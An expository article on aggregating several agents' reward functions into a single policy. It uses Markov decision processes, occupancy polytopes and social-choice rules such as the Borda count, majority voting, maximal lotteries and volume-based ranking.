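# Aggregating agents' preferences over policies: voting rules for an infinite set of alternatives

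## One decision problem, several reward functions

Policy aggregation is the problem of choosing one policy for several agents who face the same sequence of decisions but value the results differently. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) formalised the problem by combining reinforcement learning, which models the decisions, with social choice theory, which studies mathematically how a group turns individual preferences into a collective decision.

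The model is a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and, for each state and action, a probability for every possible next state. These probabilities do not depend on earlier states or actions. For example, suppose an inspectorate can visit one warehouse a day. The state is the condition of all the warehouses, the action is which one to visit, and the transition probabilities describe how quickly a neglected warehouse becomes unsafe. A reward function assigns a number to each state-action pair, with higher numbers for better outcomes.

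A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, a probability for each action. It is deterministic if one action always has probability 1, and stochastic otherwise. An agent who follows a policy for a long time collects a stream of rewards, and the return condenses that stream into one number, the long-run average:

J_i(π) = limit, as T grows, of (1/T) · E[ R_i(s₁, a₁) + … + R_i(s_T, a_T) ]

Here π is the policy, R_i is agent i's reward function, and E is the expected value over the randomness in both the policy and the environment. A second version multiplies the reward at step t by γ^t, where γ is below 1, so that earlier rewards count for more. It then multiplies the total by 1 − γ to keep it on the scale of a single reward.

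The agents share states, actions and transition probabilities, but each has its own reward function. Agent i prefers π to π′ exactly when J_i(π) is larger than J_i(π′). Each agent therefore has its own best policy, but only one policy can run.

### A three-action example

A very small case is enough to show the difficulty. There is one state and there are three actions, A, B and C, each of which leads back to the same state. A policy is then just a triple of probabilities (a, b, c) that add up to 1, and the return is the expected reward of a single step. Three agents have these rewards:

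| | A | B | C | Return from (a, b, c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | ½ | 0 | a + ½b |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 1 | ½ | b + ½c |
| Agent 3 | ½ | 0 | 1 | ½a + c |
| Sum | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

It is hard to dispute that the chosen policy should be Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy is at least as good for every agent and better for at least one. If some policy is best for every agent, this condition requires choosing such a policy. In the example, however, every policy is Pareto optimal. A policy that improved on another for one agent and harmed nobody would have a larger sum of returns, but the sum is 1.5 for all values of a, b and c. Choosing between the policies therefore requires another criterion.

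### Adding up the rewards

The obvious approach is to add the reward functions entry by entry and compute an optimal policy for the total. This maximises what economists call utilitarian social welfare. It also takes little computation, because the sum is a single reward function and standard methods apply. In the example, all policies tie, which looks reasonable given the symmetry.

Doubling agent 1's rewards from (1, ½, 0) to (2, 1, 0) changes the sums to 2 + 0 + ½ = 2.5 for A, 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 for B and 0 + ½ + 1 = 1.5 for C. Action A now wins outright, although it is the worst action for agent 2 and no agent's ranking of any two policies has changed. Doubling agent 2's rewards instead would make B win with 2.5, and doubling agent 3's would make C win with the same sum.

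Multiplying an agent's rewards by a positive number α and adding a constant β, which is an affine change, never alters the agent's ranking of policies. Every term in the average changes in the same way, so a return of J becomes αJ + β and the policies keep their order. Since the scale makes no difference to an agent's preferences, Alamdari and colleagues fix it by convention. They leave out agents who are indifferent between all policies and rescale the rest so that each agent's worst policy has return 0 and its best has return 1. The rewards in the table already have this form. This convention only settles the notation. Adding the rescaled returns together would require a further decision to count the distance from worst to best equally for every agent.

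Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that use an agent's observed behaviour to infer a reward function under which that behaviour is optimal. If R fits the behaviour, then 2R and R + 5 fit it equally well, and further observation cannot distinguish them. The size of the inferred rewards is therefore a by-product of the algorithm, but it would affect whose interests prevail if the rewards were summed over agents.

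Asking people to compare outcomes does not solve this problem. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) consider a population in which each person's chance of picking one response over another depends on the difference between their rewards for the two. Unless that dependence is linear, two populations can make the same choices in the same proportions but differ in total reward, even when there are only two responses. In the extreme case where everyone picks the response with the higher reward, the population can split evenly even if the difference in reward is ten times as large for one half as for the other.

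The difficulty also arises when rewards are combined in ways other than addition. For example, *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) considers several reward functions at once and scores a policy by a generalised p-mean, which raises each agent's total reward to the power p, averages the results, and takes the p-th root.

With p = 1, the power mean ranks policies as the sum does, and as p falls it gives more weight to the worst-off agent. Doubling one agent's returns doesn't change the geometric mean's ranking, because it multiplies every policy's score by the same factor. Adding a constant to one agent's rewards can still change that ranking. Either change can alter the ranking under the minimum, which is the limit as p goes to −∞.

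### The older doubt about comparing utilities

Economists met the same obstacle long before anyone inferred rewards from behaviour. William Stanley Jevons wrote in *The Theory of Political Economy* that he saw no means of comparing the amount of feeling in one mind with that in another. Narens and Luce (1983) quote this passage as typical of the arguments later theorists used. Lionel Robbins took a milder view in a 1938 text, which Hammond (1991) quotes at the start of *Interpersonal comparisons of utility*. Robbins did make such comparisons, but he thought them "more like judgments of value than judgments of verifiable fact", and he agreed that economists should keep exploring what follows from them.

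Adding utilities can still be defended. *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) derives from a set of ethical postulates a social welfare function that is a weighted sum of individual utilities. In Harsanyi's account, the weights have an objective basis or rest on value judgements, depending on how much factual information is available about the individuals. Hammond also defends an idealised utilitarianism, based on an ethical concept of utility. The dispute is over where the weights come from, and behaviour in a Markov decision process does not determine them.

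*Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice* (Morreau and Weymark, 2016) distinguishes a real change in someone's well-being from a change in the scale that represents it. In the example, a utilitarian has good reason to move to A if agent 1 has come to care twice as much about the outcome, but the move is absurd if someone has merely switched units. The new numbers, (2, 1, 0), are the same in both cases, so a rule that ignores affine changes is unaffected by a switch of units but also fails to respond when agent 1 comes to care more.

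Practical work still has to pick a scale. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes one way to combine stakeholders' views on who should receive a donor heart. Each person's priorities are represented as a list of weights, and the lists are scaled to Euclidean length 1 and averaged. The method needs a common normalisation, and the paper notes that each list could instead be scaled to add up to 1. The two conventions can give different answers. If one stakeholder has weights (1, 0) and another has (1, 1), the ratio of the first criterion to the second in the average is about 2.4 to 1 under the first convention and 3 to 1 under the second.

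### Conflicting preferences or noisy evidence

The scale problem would look different if the agents were all trying to express the same thing. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia study that case in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers* (2021). Each teacher acts optimally for its own reward function, which is a noisy copy of one underlying function, and the aim is to find a policy that does well under the underlying function. To support this assumption of a shared function, they cite John Rawls's analogy between morality and grammar, in which people share a set of moral rules but apply them imperfectly.

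Noothigattu and colleagues use the uniform mixture as their benchmark. It picks one teacher at random at the start of each run and follows that teacher's policy to the end. Under certain conditions on the noise, the mixture's expected shortfall from the true optimum is bounded, but the bound does not shrink to zero as teachers are added. The researchers prove that no algorithm can beat the mixture in the worst case. Their construction starts from a single state with three actions, where the noise makes each action optimal for exactly a third of the teachers, although one action is better than the others. They then build two versions of the problem with different best actions but the same distribution of teachers' policies, so no algorithm could distinguish the versions even with unlimited data.

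On this reading, if the noise averages out to zero, the natural estimate of the true reward in the three-action example is the mean of the three functions, which is ½ for every action. The actions are then equally good, and the disagreement is error. If the agents instead want different things, A leaves agent 2 with nothing, B leaves agent 3 with nothing and C leaves agent 1 with nothing, so the choice of action decides who bears the loss. *Policy Aggregation* assumes that the agents want different things. Halpern and colleagues observe that fine-tuning language models on human judgements usually treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth.

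### Voting on a finite list

If only the order of an agent's preferences is reliable, it is natural to use a voting rule that depends only on that order. The relevant rules here are positional scoring rules. With m candidates, such a rule fixes a list of m scores from high to low. Each voter's first choice receives the first score, the second choice the second, and so on, and the candidate with the largest total wins. Plurality uses the scores (1, 0, …, 0). The k-approval rule gives 1 point to each voter's top k candidates and 0 to the others. The Borda count uses (m − 1, m − 2, …, 1, 0), so each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate they rank below it.

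The choice of scores can change the winner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives an example with three candidates. Of every 100 voters, 34 rank them x, y, z from best to worst, 33 rank them y, z, x, and 33 rank them z, y, x.

| Rule | Scores | x | y | z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1, 0, 0 | 34 | 33 | 33 | x |
| 2-approval | 1, 1, 0 | 34 | 100 | 66 | y |
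| Borda | 2, 1, 0 | 68 | 133 | 99 | y |

Borda's total for y is 34 × 1 + 33 × 2 + 33 × 1 = 133. Plurality counts only first places, so it elects x although 66 voters put x last. Broadly acceptable candidates do well under Borda. Halpern and colleagues report the standard complaint that Borda can favour bland options over distinctive ones that attract both strong support and strong opposition.

Without comparisons of scale between agents, aggregation is limited by Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. With more than two alternatives, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking while respecting unanimous preferences, avoiding a dictator and satisfying independence of irrelevant alternatives. Independence requires the collective order of two alternatives to depend only on how individuals rank those two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia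 of Philosophy, Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the theorem still holds when individuals have numerical utilities, as long as each person's scale may undergo its own affine change. The theorem therefore applies to agents with inferred reward functions, whose scales can each be changed in this way.

Scoring rules violate independence. In the three-action example, agent 1 ranks the actions A, B, C; agent 2 ranks them B, C, A; and agent 3 ranks them C, A, B. Each action has one first place, one second and one third, so plurality gives each 1 point, 2-approval gives each 2, and Borda gives each 2 + 1 + 0 = 3. Doubling agent 1's rewards changes none of these totals. But if C is removed, A beats B by two votes to one, even though no agent's preference between A and B has changed. How a scoring rule ranks two candidates therefore depends on which others are listed, and this list omits every policy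 that mixes the actions, such as (½, ½, 0), which gives the agents returns of ¾, ½ and ¼.

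## How a reward function ranks policies, and why the ranks cannot be counted

In the three-action example, a policy is a list of three probabilities and the return is a weighted sum of them. With several states, the return is no longer a weighted sum of the policy's action probabilities, because the choice made in one state affects how often the others come up. It becomes a weighted sum again if we describe a policy by how much time it spends on each state-action pair instead of what it does in each state.

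### Occupancy measures

The occupancy measure of a policy π gives, for every state s and action a, the long-run share of time that the process is in s while the agent takes a:

d_π(s, a) = limit, as T grows, of (1/T) · [ P(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + … + P(s_T = s, a_T = a) ]

Here P is the probability of an event when the agent follows π. The discounted version starts at t = 0 and gives step t the weight (1 − γ)γ^t:

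d_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · [ P(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γ · P(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ² · P(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + … ]

The weights add up to 1 because 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1 − γ). The occupancies of all state-action pairs therefore add up to 1 in both versions.

The return now takes the same form as in the three-action example. The expected reward at step t is the sum, over all pairs, of the probability of the pair times its reward. Averaging over steps turns those probabilities into occupancies, which gives

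J_i(π) = sum over all pairs (s, a) of d_π(s, a) · R_i(s, a)

This is the dot product of the occupancy measure and the reward function. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) proves the identity for both versions and calls it well known.

Not every list of shares can arise from a policy. Nobody can spend all their time in a state that the process leaves at every step. In the average-reward version, an occupancy measure has to meet three conditions:

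- every d(s, a) is at least 0;
- all the d(s, a) add up to 1;
- for every state s, the total time spent in s equals the rate at which the process enters s, which is the sum of d(s′, a′) · P(s | s′, a′) over all pairs (s′, a′).

In the discounted version, the last condition instead requires the total for s to equal (1 − γ) times the probability of starting in s, plus γ times the same sum. Adding these equations over all states gives T = (1 − γ) + γT, where T is the total over all states, so T = 1 without a separate condition.

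All these conditions are linear equations or inequalities, so the points that satisfy them form a polytope, the counterpart of a polygon in any number of dimensions. It is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. In the warehouse problem that Alamdari and colleagues use for their experiments, each of five warehouses can be normal, risky or in an incident, so there are 3⁵ = 243 states. The inspector can visit one warehouse or none, so there are 6 actions. An occupancy measure has 243 × 6 = 1,458 entries. The equations remove 243 degrees of freedom, which leaves a polytope of 1,215 dimensions.

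To get from an occupancy measure back to a policy, one divides the time spent on each action by the time spent in the state:

π(a | s) = d(s, a) / (sum of d(s, a′) over all actions a′)

If the process spends no time in a state, the choice of action there doesn't affect the return, and the usual convention is to give all actions equal probability.

### Flat slices through the polytope

All policies that give an agent a return of v satisfy one linear equation, so they lie on a flat slice through the polytope. A different v gives a parallel slice. The agent is indifferent between policies on the same slice and prefers slices further along a fixed direction, which the reward function determines. A positive affine change of rewards changes the returns assigned to the slices, but not their positions or order.

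The points of a polytope that lie farthest in any one direction always include a corner. Corners of this polytope correspond to deterministic policies, so every reward function has an optimal deterministic policy, as Zahavy and colleagues note. Several agents slice the same polytope in different directions, and their favourite corners usually differ. Alamdari and colleagues treat the points of the polytope as candidates. Each agent's ballot ranks that agent's slices, and all points within a slice are tied.

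### A two-state example

For example, a process might have two states and two actions, where "stay" keeps it in its current state and "go" moves it to the other. One agent receives a reward of 1 for each step spent in the first state, whatever the action, and 0 for each step in the second.

The agent spends a share x of its time on "stay" in the first state and a share y on "stay" in the second. It leaves the first state as often as it enters it, so it must spend the same share, g, on "go" in each state. The shares add up to 1, so x + y + 2g = 1, and none of the three can be negative. The possible values of (x, y, g) therefore form a triangle. The agent's return is the total share of time it spends in the first state, x + g.

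| Corner (x, y, g) | What the policy does | Return |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | stays in the first state, goes from the second | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | goes from the first state, stays in the second | 0 |
| (0, 0, ½) | goes from both, so it alternates | ½ |

Substituting g = (1 − x − y)/2 gives a return of (1 + x − y)/2. The agent's slices are therefore the lines on which x − y is constant. One runs from the alternating corner to the midpoint of the opposite edge, and the return is ½ everywhere on it.

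There are four deterministic policies but only three corners. The missing policy stays in both states, so its occupancy depends on where it starts, and the recovery formula fails on the edge where g = 0. At x = 0.3, y = 0.7, for example, the formula gives "stay" with probability 1 in both states, but a process that starts in the first state then spends all its time there, not 30% of it.

Some policies come close, however. Suppose the agent leaves the first state with probability 0.007 and the second with probability 0.003. For entries and exits to balance, it must spend 30% of its time in the first state, so g is only 0.3 × 0.007 = 0.0021. Smaller probabilities in the same ratio get arbitrarily close to the edge. Because the edge is a line, it has no area, so the gap does not affect any rule based on area.

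Discounting removes the difficulty, because the starting state enters the equations. With γ = ½ and an equal chance of starting in either state, the polytope is a quadrilateral with one deterministic policy at each corner. The agent's returns are ½ for staying in both states, ¾ for staying in the first and going from the second, ¼ for the reverse, and ½ for going from both. The highest return is now ¾, before any rescaling, because half of all runs begin in the second state, which gives no reward, and the first step carries half the weight.

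### What counting would require

Applying the Borda count to policies requires counting how many policies each agent ranks below a given one. In the three-action example, agent 1 gets a return of ½ from B and ¾ from (½, ½, 0). The policies that agent 1 ranks below B fill half the triangle, and those it ranks below (½, ½, 0) fill more. Both regions contain infinitely many policies, and in the set-theoretic sense equally many, because their points can be paired one to one. A policy scores 0 with an agent if it is among that agent's worst and infinity otherwise. Every policy in the triangle then has an infinite total, so the rule cannot distinguish between them.

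Dividing by the number of candidates does not help, because infinity divided by infinity has no definite value. Rules that approve an agent's top k candidates fail because no policy can come second. For any policy that is not the agent's best, the policy halfway along the straight line to the best one has a return strictly between the two. "The top five" therefore has no meaning. Only plurality still works, because it depends just on which policies an agent likes best.

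### Counting deterministic policies only

Allowing only deterministic policies makes the set of alternatives finite. With |A| actions and |S| states, there are |A|^|S| such policies, and Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that any standard voting rule could in theory work on them. They reject this approach as impractical. The warehouse problem has 6^243 deterministic policies, a number with 190 digits.

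The restriction would also exclude useful policies in a problem small enough to enumerate. In the three-action example, it leaves only A, B and C, each of which gives some agent a return of 0. It excludes the uniform policy (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), which gives all three agents ½. A single agent loses nothing, because some corner is always optimal for it. For a group, the best compromise may lie in the interior, where no policy can be the unique optimum of a single reward function. Zahavy and colleagues prove a related point for goals that are convex functions of the occupancy measure. For instance, when the goal is to spread the time as evenly as possible, some problems have no optimal deterministic policy.

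Counting also gives weight to duplicates. Suppose the example gains a fourth action, C′, with the same effects and rewards as C, and tied candidates share the points for their places. Agent 1 gives 3 points to A, 2 to B and ½ each to C and C′. Agent 2 gives 3 to B, 1½ each to C and C′, and 0 to A. Agent 3 gives 2½ each to C and C′, 1 to A and 0 to B. The totals are 4 for A, 5 for B and 4½ each for C and C′. B now wins, although all three actions tied before C′ was added and C′ gives the agents nothing they couldn't already get from C.

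Such duplicates are common among deterministic policies. If the two-state process starts in the first state and the policy stays there, its choice in the second state never matters, so two entries on the list describe the same behaviour. Halpern and colleagues discuss the same weakness of the Borda count in language model training, where the candidates are sampled responses and one answer can appear in many paraphrases. The number of versions of an answer on the list then depends on the sampling as much as on anyone's preferences.

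### Counting on a grid

A grid brings mixtures back. One can allow only policies whose probabilities are multiples of ½, or ⅓, or ¼, and apply the Borda count to those. In the three-action example this gives the following winners, again with shared points for ties:

| Grid spacing | Policies | Highest total | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | all |
| ½ | 6 | 7½ | all |
| ⅓ | 10 | 14 | (⅓, ⅔, 0), (0, ⅓, ⅔), (⅔, 0, ⅓) |
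| ¼ | 15 | 22 | (¼, ¾, 0), (0, ¼, ¾), (¾, 0, ¼) |

The third row uses a grid of thirds, on which each agent's ten returns are 0, ⅙, ⅓, ⅓, ½, ½, ⅔, ⅔, ⅚ and 1. The policy (⅓, ⅔, 0) gives the agents returns of ⅔, ⅔ and ⅙. A return of ⅔ earns 6½ points because six policies are below it and one is level with it, and a return of ⅙ earns 1 point, so the policy's total is 6½ + 6½ + 1 = 14. The uniform policy gives every agent a return of ½, which earns 4½ points, so its total is 13½.

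The winner thus changes with the grid spacing even though the agents' rewards stay the same. The result would converge as the grid became finer, but the limit depends on whether the grid is evenly spaced in action probabilities or in occupancies, because equal steps in one are generally not equal steps in the other. The number of grid points also grows faster than the number of deterministic policies. Even two values for each of the 1,215 dimensions of the warehouse polytope would give 2^1215 combinations, more than 10^365.

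For language models, Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that, instead of counting sampled responses equally, weights each one by the share of the response space lying closer to it than to any other sample. Responses in a crowded region then count for less, and adding a near-copy barely changes the learned rewards. The results still depend on the chosen measure of distance between responses.

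### Majority votes between policies

Pairwise majority voting counts only voters, so it avoids the problem of counting candidates. It compares two policies by how many agents prefer each one. A policy that no other policy beats would be a natural choice.

The three-action example has no such policy. The uniform policy gives agent 1 a return of ½, which equals ½(a + b + c) because the probabilities add up to 1. Agent 1 therefore prefers (a, b, c) to the uniform policy when

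a + ½b > ½(a + b + c), that is, when a > c.

The same calculation shows that agent 2 prefers (a, b, c) to the uniform policy when b > a, and agent 3 does when c > b. Ignoring ties, the three probabilities can be ordered in six ways, which divide the triangle into six equal parts. Two agents prefer (a, b, c) in three of these orders (a > c > b, b > a > c and c > b > a), so the policies in half the triangle beat the uniform policy by two votes to one. One such policy is (½, ⅙, ⅓), which gives the three agents returns of 7/12, ⅓ and 7/12.

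Every other policy also loses a majority vote to some alternative. Moving a little probability from B to A raises the returns of agents 1 and 3 and lowers agent 2's. Moving probability from C to B benefits agents 1 and 2, and moving it from A to C benefits agents 2 and 3. Every policy gives positive probability to at least one action, so at least one of these moves is available, and a majority supports it. Repeating the moves leads around the triangle endlessly, although each agent's preferences are consistent.

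Cycles like this also arise outside this example. *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium and Deep Covering in Multidimensional Electoral Competition* (Duggan and Jackson, 2005) considers elections in which two candidates choose positions in a space of policies. It cites a 1967 result by Plott that, when the space has more than one dimension, there is typically no pair of fixed positions at which neither candidate would want to move. With a single state and two actions, by contrast, the polytope is a line segment. Each agent then wants as much as possible of one action, and the action favored by the larger group wins.

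The Copeland rule is one way to pick a winner despite a cycle. It chooses the candidate with the best record of wins and losses in pairwise contests. On a continuum of policies, however, the original counting problem returns, because a policy usually beats infinitely many others.

### Maximal lotteries

Another response to cycles is to choose a lottery, which is a probability distribution over candidates. The majority margin of p over q is the share of voters who prefer p minus the share who prefer q. A lottery is maximal if its expected margin against every candidate is at least 0. Its expected margin against every other lottery is then also at least 0. According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), Kreweras first considered maximal lotteries in 1965, and Fishburn independently proposed them in 1984 and studied them in more detail.

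Suppose A, B and C are the only candidates in the three-action example. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a margin of ⅔ − ⅓ = ⅓. Drawing one of the three with equal probability is a maximal lottery. Its expected margin against A, for example, is ⅓ · (0 − ⅓ + ⅓) = 0. If one candidate beats all the others, the maximal lottery selects it with probability 1.

A maximal lottery always exists when the set of alternatives is finite. The margins define the payoffs of a symmetric two-player zero-sum game. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that this game has an optimal random strategy, which is a maximal lottery, and linear programming can find it. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), which applies maximal lotteries to language models, also uses a finite set of alternatives.

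Adding an exact copy C′ of C does no harm, because the two can share C's probability of ⅓ while A and B keep theirs. Halpern and colleagues point out that approximate copies can still change the lottery, however close they are. For instance, let C″ be the policy (0, ε, 1 − ε), with ε tiny. Agents 1 and 2 prefer C″ to C, and it does exactly as well against A and B as C does. The maximal lottery then gives C″ the whole ⅓ and gives C none. On a continuum, every policy has neighbours like this, because the majority-backed moves described above can be arbitrarily small.

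### Voting on samples of behaviour

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) applies maximal lotteries to policies under the name "minimax winner". Raters judge only which of two trajectories is better, where each trajectory is a sequence of states and actions sampled from one policy. The preference for one policy over another is the average result of such comparisons.

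The average is linear in each policy's trajectory probabilities, so a continuous version of the minimax theorem applies to any convex and compact class of policies, and a minimax winner always exists. A lottery over policies is unnecessary, because a single policy that produces the same mixture of trajectories does equally well. In the three-action example, where each trajectory is a single action, the uniform policy has an expected margin of 0 against every other policy, so it is a minimax winner.

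To find a minimax winner, Swamy and colleagues sample several trajectories from the current policy, reward each according to how often raters prefer it to the others, and train the policy on those rewards. They tested this on three simulated populations combined. Each population had consistent preferences over three options, but the combined preferences formed a cycle. The method came very close to the exact minimax winner, while training on a learned reward function usually ended near a single option, because a reward function puts the options in one order and so can't represent a cycle.

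Their method was less reliable when the researchers flipped some of the raters' answers at random. It performed about as well as the learned reward function in some simulated control tasks and noticeably worse in others. All the raters were simulated, so the results do not indicate how often real populations form cycles.

Researchers also apply this idea to language models, usually under the name "Nash learning from human feedback". Halpern and colleagues report a theoretical argument in its favour. Suppose raters choose the response with the higher reward more reliably as the difference in reward grows, and let η measure how sharply their reliability rises. When η is large, the total reward from the best policy can be up to about η/2 times that from a maximal lottery, and no rule that receives one comparison from each rater can guarantee a smaller factor. For the Borda winner, the worst-case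 factor is at least about η. The result assumes that all rewards lie on a common scale from 0 to 1, so it relies on the kind of comparison between people that rank-based methods were meant to avoid.

### Voting on expected returns

An agent who compares policies by expected return casts a full vote for the policy with the higher return, however small the difference. The policy (½, ⅙, ⅓) therefore beats the uniform policy by two votes to one, as shown above, although the two tie under sampled comparisons. When agents vote this way, the margin is no longer linear, so the step that turned a lottery into a single policy fails.

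Existence also becomes harder to prove. The policy (⅓ + ε, ⅓ − ε, ⅓) beats the uniform policy whenever 0 < ε ≤ ⅓, but at ε = 0 the two are identical and tie, so the margin jumps from ⅓ to 0. Duggan and Jackson explain that such jumps prevent the standard existence theorems from applying to elections over several dimensions. They restore existence by letting indifferent voters favour either candidate as needed, instead of requiring them to toss a fair coin.

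Whether an equilibrium exists under a fixed rule for ties depends on more than the number of voters and dimensions. Duggan (2007), in *Equilibrium existence for zero-sum games and spatial models of elections*, proves that one exists in a multidimensional model with three voters, but an example with nine voters violates a key condition of the theorem. Barelli, Govindan and Wilson (2013), in *Competition for a Majority*, acknowledge an existence result by Duggan for two dimensions and three voters, but construct games of that size without a value, meaning that the payoff one player can guarantee is less than the payoff the opponent can hold that player to.

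Barelli and colleagues also give conditions that do suffice, which roughly require that a player can escape an unfavourable tie by changing position slightly. This holds for typical preferences when the space consists of the voters' favourite policies and mixtures of them, and the number of dimensions is at least the number of voters minus one. The warehouse polytope has enough dimensions but the wrong shape, because the mixtures of ten agents' favourite policies, one per agent, fill at most nine of its 1,215 dimensions. These results also concern candidates who care only about winning a majority, whereas Fishburn's maximal lotteries depend on the size of the margin.

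In the three-action example, the equal lottery over A, B and C is no longer maximal, because (½, ⅙, ⅓) beats A and B and loses only to C. One can construct a maximal lottery by drawing the triangle with equal sides and picking a point uniformly at random on its boundary. Agent 1's return changes linearly from 1 to ½ along the edge from A to B, from ½ to 0 from B to C, and from 0 to 1 from C to A. Across the three edges, every return between 0 and 1 is therefore equally likely. By symmetry, the same is true for agents 2 and 3.

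An agent whose return from some fixed policy is v therefore prefers that policy with probability v and the randomly drawn one with probability 1 − v. The fixed policy's expected number of votes is the sum of the three agents' returns from it, which is 1.5. That leaves an expected 1.5 of the three votes for the drawn policy, so the lottery ties with every policy in the triangle.

Averaging the lottery into one policy gives (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), which loses to half the triangle. The agents would therefore have to draw one policy at the start and keep it for the whole run. Each agent's expected return is ½, but its return from the policy drawn is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so each has a one-in-ten chance of getting less than 0.1.

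## Using volume in place of a count

In the three-action example, agent 1 ranks infinitely many policies below B and infinitely many below (½, ½, 0), but the first set fills half the triangle and the second fills seven eighths of it. Alamdari and colleagues therefore replace the number of policies an agent ranks lower with the fraction of the polytope's volume that those policies occupy. This gives phrases such as "the top 10%" a definite meaning again.

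### Return distribution and volume rank

Suppose we draw a policy uniformly at random from the occupancy polytope O, so that regions of equal volume are equally likely to contain it. Agent i's return from the random policy is then a random number, and the distribution of that number is the agent's return distribution. Its cumulative form is

F_i(v) = vol(the part of O where agent i's return is at most v) / vol(O)

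The volume rank of a policy π is F_i(J_i(π)), the probability that agent i finds a random policy no better than π. It is 0 for the agent's worst policies and 1 for its best.

In a finite election, it matters whether we count only the candidates an agent ranks below π or also those tied with it. When we measure volume instead, both versions give the same number, because the policies tied with π form a flat slice with zero volume. The only exception would be an agent who is indifferent between all policies, and Alamdari and colleagues exclude such agents.

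We have to measure volume in the polytope's own dimension. The warehouse polytope has 1,215 dimensions but lies in a 1,458-dimensional space, where its volume is 0, just as a flat triangle has no volume in three dimensions. The choice of coordinates within the polytope doesn't matter, because a linear change of coordinates multiplies all volumes by the same factor, which cancels when we divide by vol(O).

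An affine change of rewards also leaves volume rank unchanged. The agent still ranks the policies in the same order, so the set of policies it ranks no higher than π has the same volume as before. For instance, doubling agent 1's rewards raises its return for (½, ½, 0) from ¾ to 1½, but the policy's volume rank stays at ⅞.

### The three-action example

For v up to ½, the policies that give agent 1 a return of at most v form a small triangle with one corner at C. Along the edge from C to B, the return is ½b, so it reaches v at b = 2v. Along the edge from C to A, the return is a, so it reaches v at a = v. The small triangle has the same angle at C as the full triangle, and its sides along these edges are 2v and v times as long. Its share of the area is therefore 2v · v, so F(v) = 2v² for agent 1.

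When v is above ½, it is easier to measure the policies with a return above v, which form a small triangle at A. The return falls from 1 to ½ along the edge to B and from 1 to 0 along the edge to C. It reaches v after a fraction 2(1 − v) of the first edge and 1 − v of the second, so the small triangle has a share of 2(1 − v)². Hence

F(v) = 2v² for v up to ½, and F(v) = 1 − 2(1 − v)² for v above ½.

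By symmetry, agents 2 and 3 have the same F.

| Return | 0 | ¼ | ½ | ¾ | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume rank | 0 | ⅛ | ½ | ⅞ | 1 |

The two-state example also has this F, because its polytope is a triangle whose corners give returns of 1, ½ and 0.

Volume rank depends on more than the order of the three actions. Suppose agent 1's reward for B is t instead of ½, with t between 0 and 1. The slice through B then meets the opposite edge at the mixture that gives A probability t and C probability 1 − t. The slice cuts off a share t of the triangle on C's side, so B's volume rank is t. A Borda count over the three actions gives B one point for every such t. The extra information still comes from the agent's ranking, which includes mixtures and ranks B equal to this mixture of A and C.

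### Why the return distribution has a single peak

The slope of F_i at v is the density f_i(v) of the return distribution. This density is proportional to the size of the slice at v, since a larger slice means more policies have returns close to v. In the three-action example, the slices are line segments, and the density is 4v up to v = ½, where it peaks at 2, and 4(1 − v) after that.

Alamdari and colleagues observe that the density never has more than one peak, which follows from the Brunn–Minkowski inequality. Take two slices of the polytope and a third halfway between them. Because the polytope is convex, the third slice contains the midpoint of every line segment from a point in the first to a point in the second. In a polytope of d dimensions, the inequality then implies that the (d − 1)th root of the third slice's volume is at least the average of the corresponding roots for the other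 two. The third slice therefore can't be smaller than both of the others, so the density can't fall and then rise again.

F_i is therefore convex up to the peak and concave beyond it. The peak may lie at either end. An agent with rewards (1, 0, 0) has F(v) = 1 − (1 − v)², which is concave throughout, while one with rewards (1, 1, 0) has F(v) = v², which is convex throughout. This matters for computation because maximising a sum of concave functions over a polytope is a standard tractable problem, while maximising a sum of convex ones can be hard.

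The distribution of an agent's returns also has the stronger property of being log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density is concave. The uniform distribution on a convex polytope is log-concave, and an agent's return is a one-dimensional projection of it. *Near-Optimal Oracle Bounds for Isotropic Rounding* (Liu, Stepin and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard fact that such projections are also log-concave. Once the density of returns starts to fall, it must therefore fall at least exponentially.

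### Computing volumes

Few polytopes have volumes as easy to calculate as the triangle's. *Estimating the Volume of a Union of Convex Bodies* (2026) cites the result that computing the volume of a general polytope exactly is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method of counting that works for all such problems.

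Approximating the volume is much easier than computing it exactly. In 1991, Dyer, Frieze and Kannan published a randomised algorithm that estimates the volume of a convex body to within any chosen relative error ε, with high probability, in time polynomial in the dimension and 1/ε. Alamdari and colleagues treat it as a subroutine and measure the complexity of their own algorithms by the number of calls to it.

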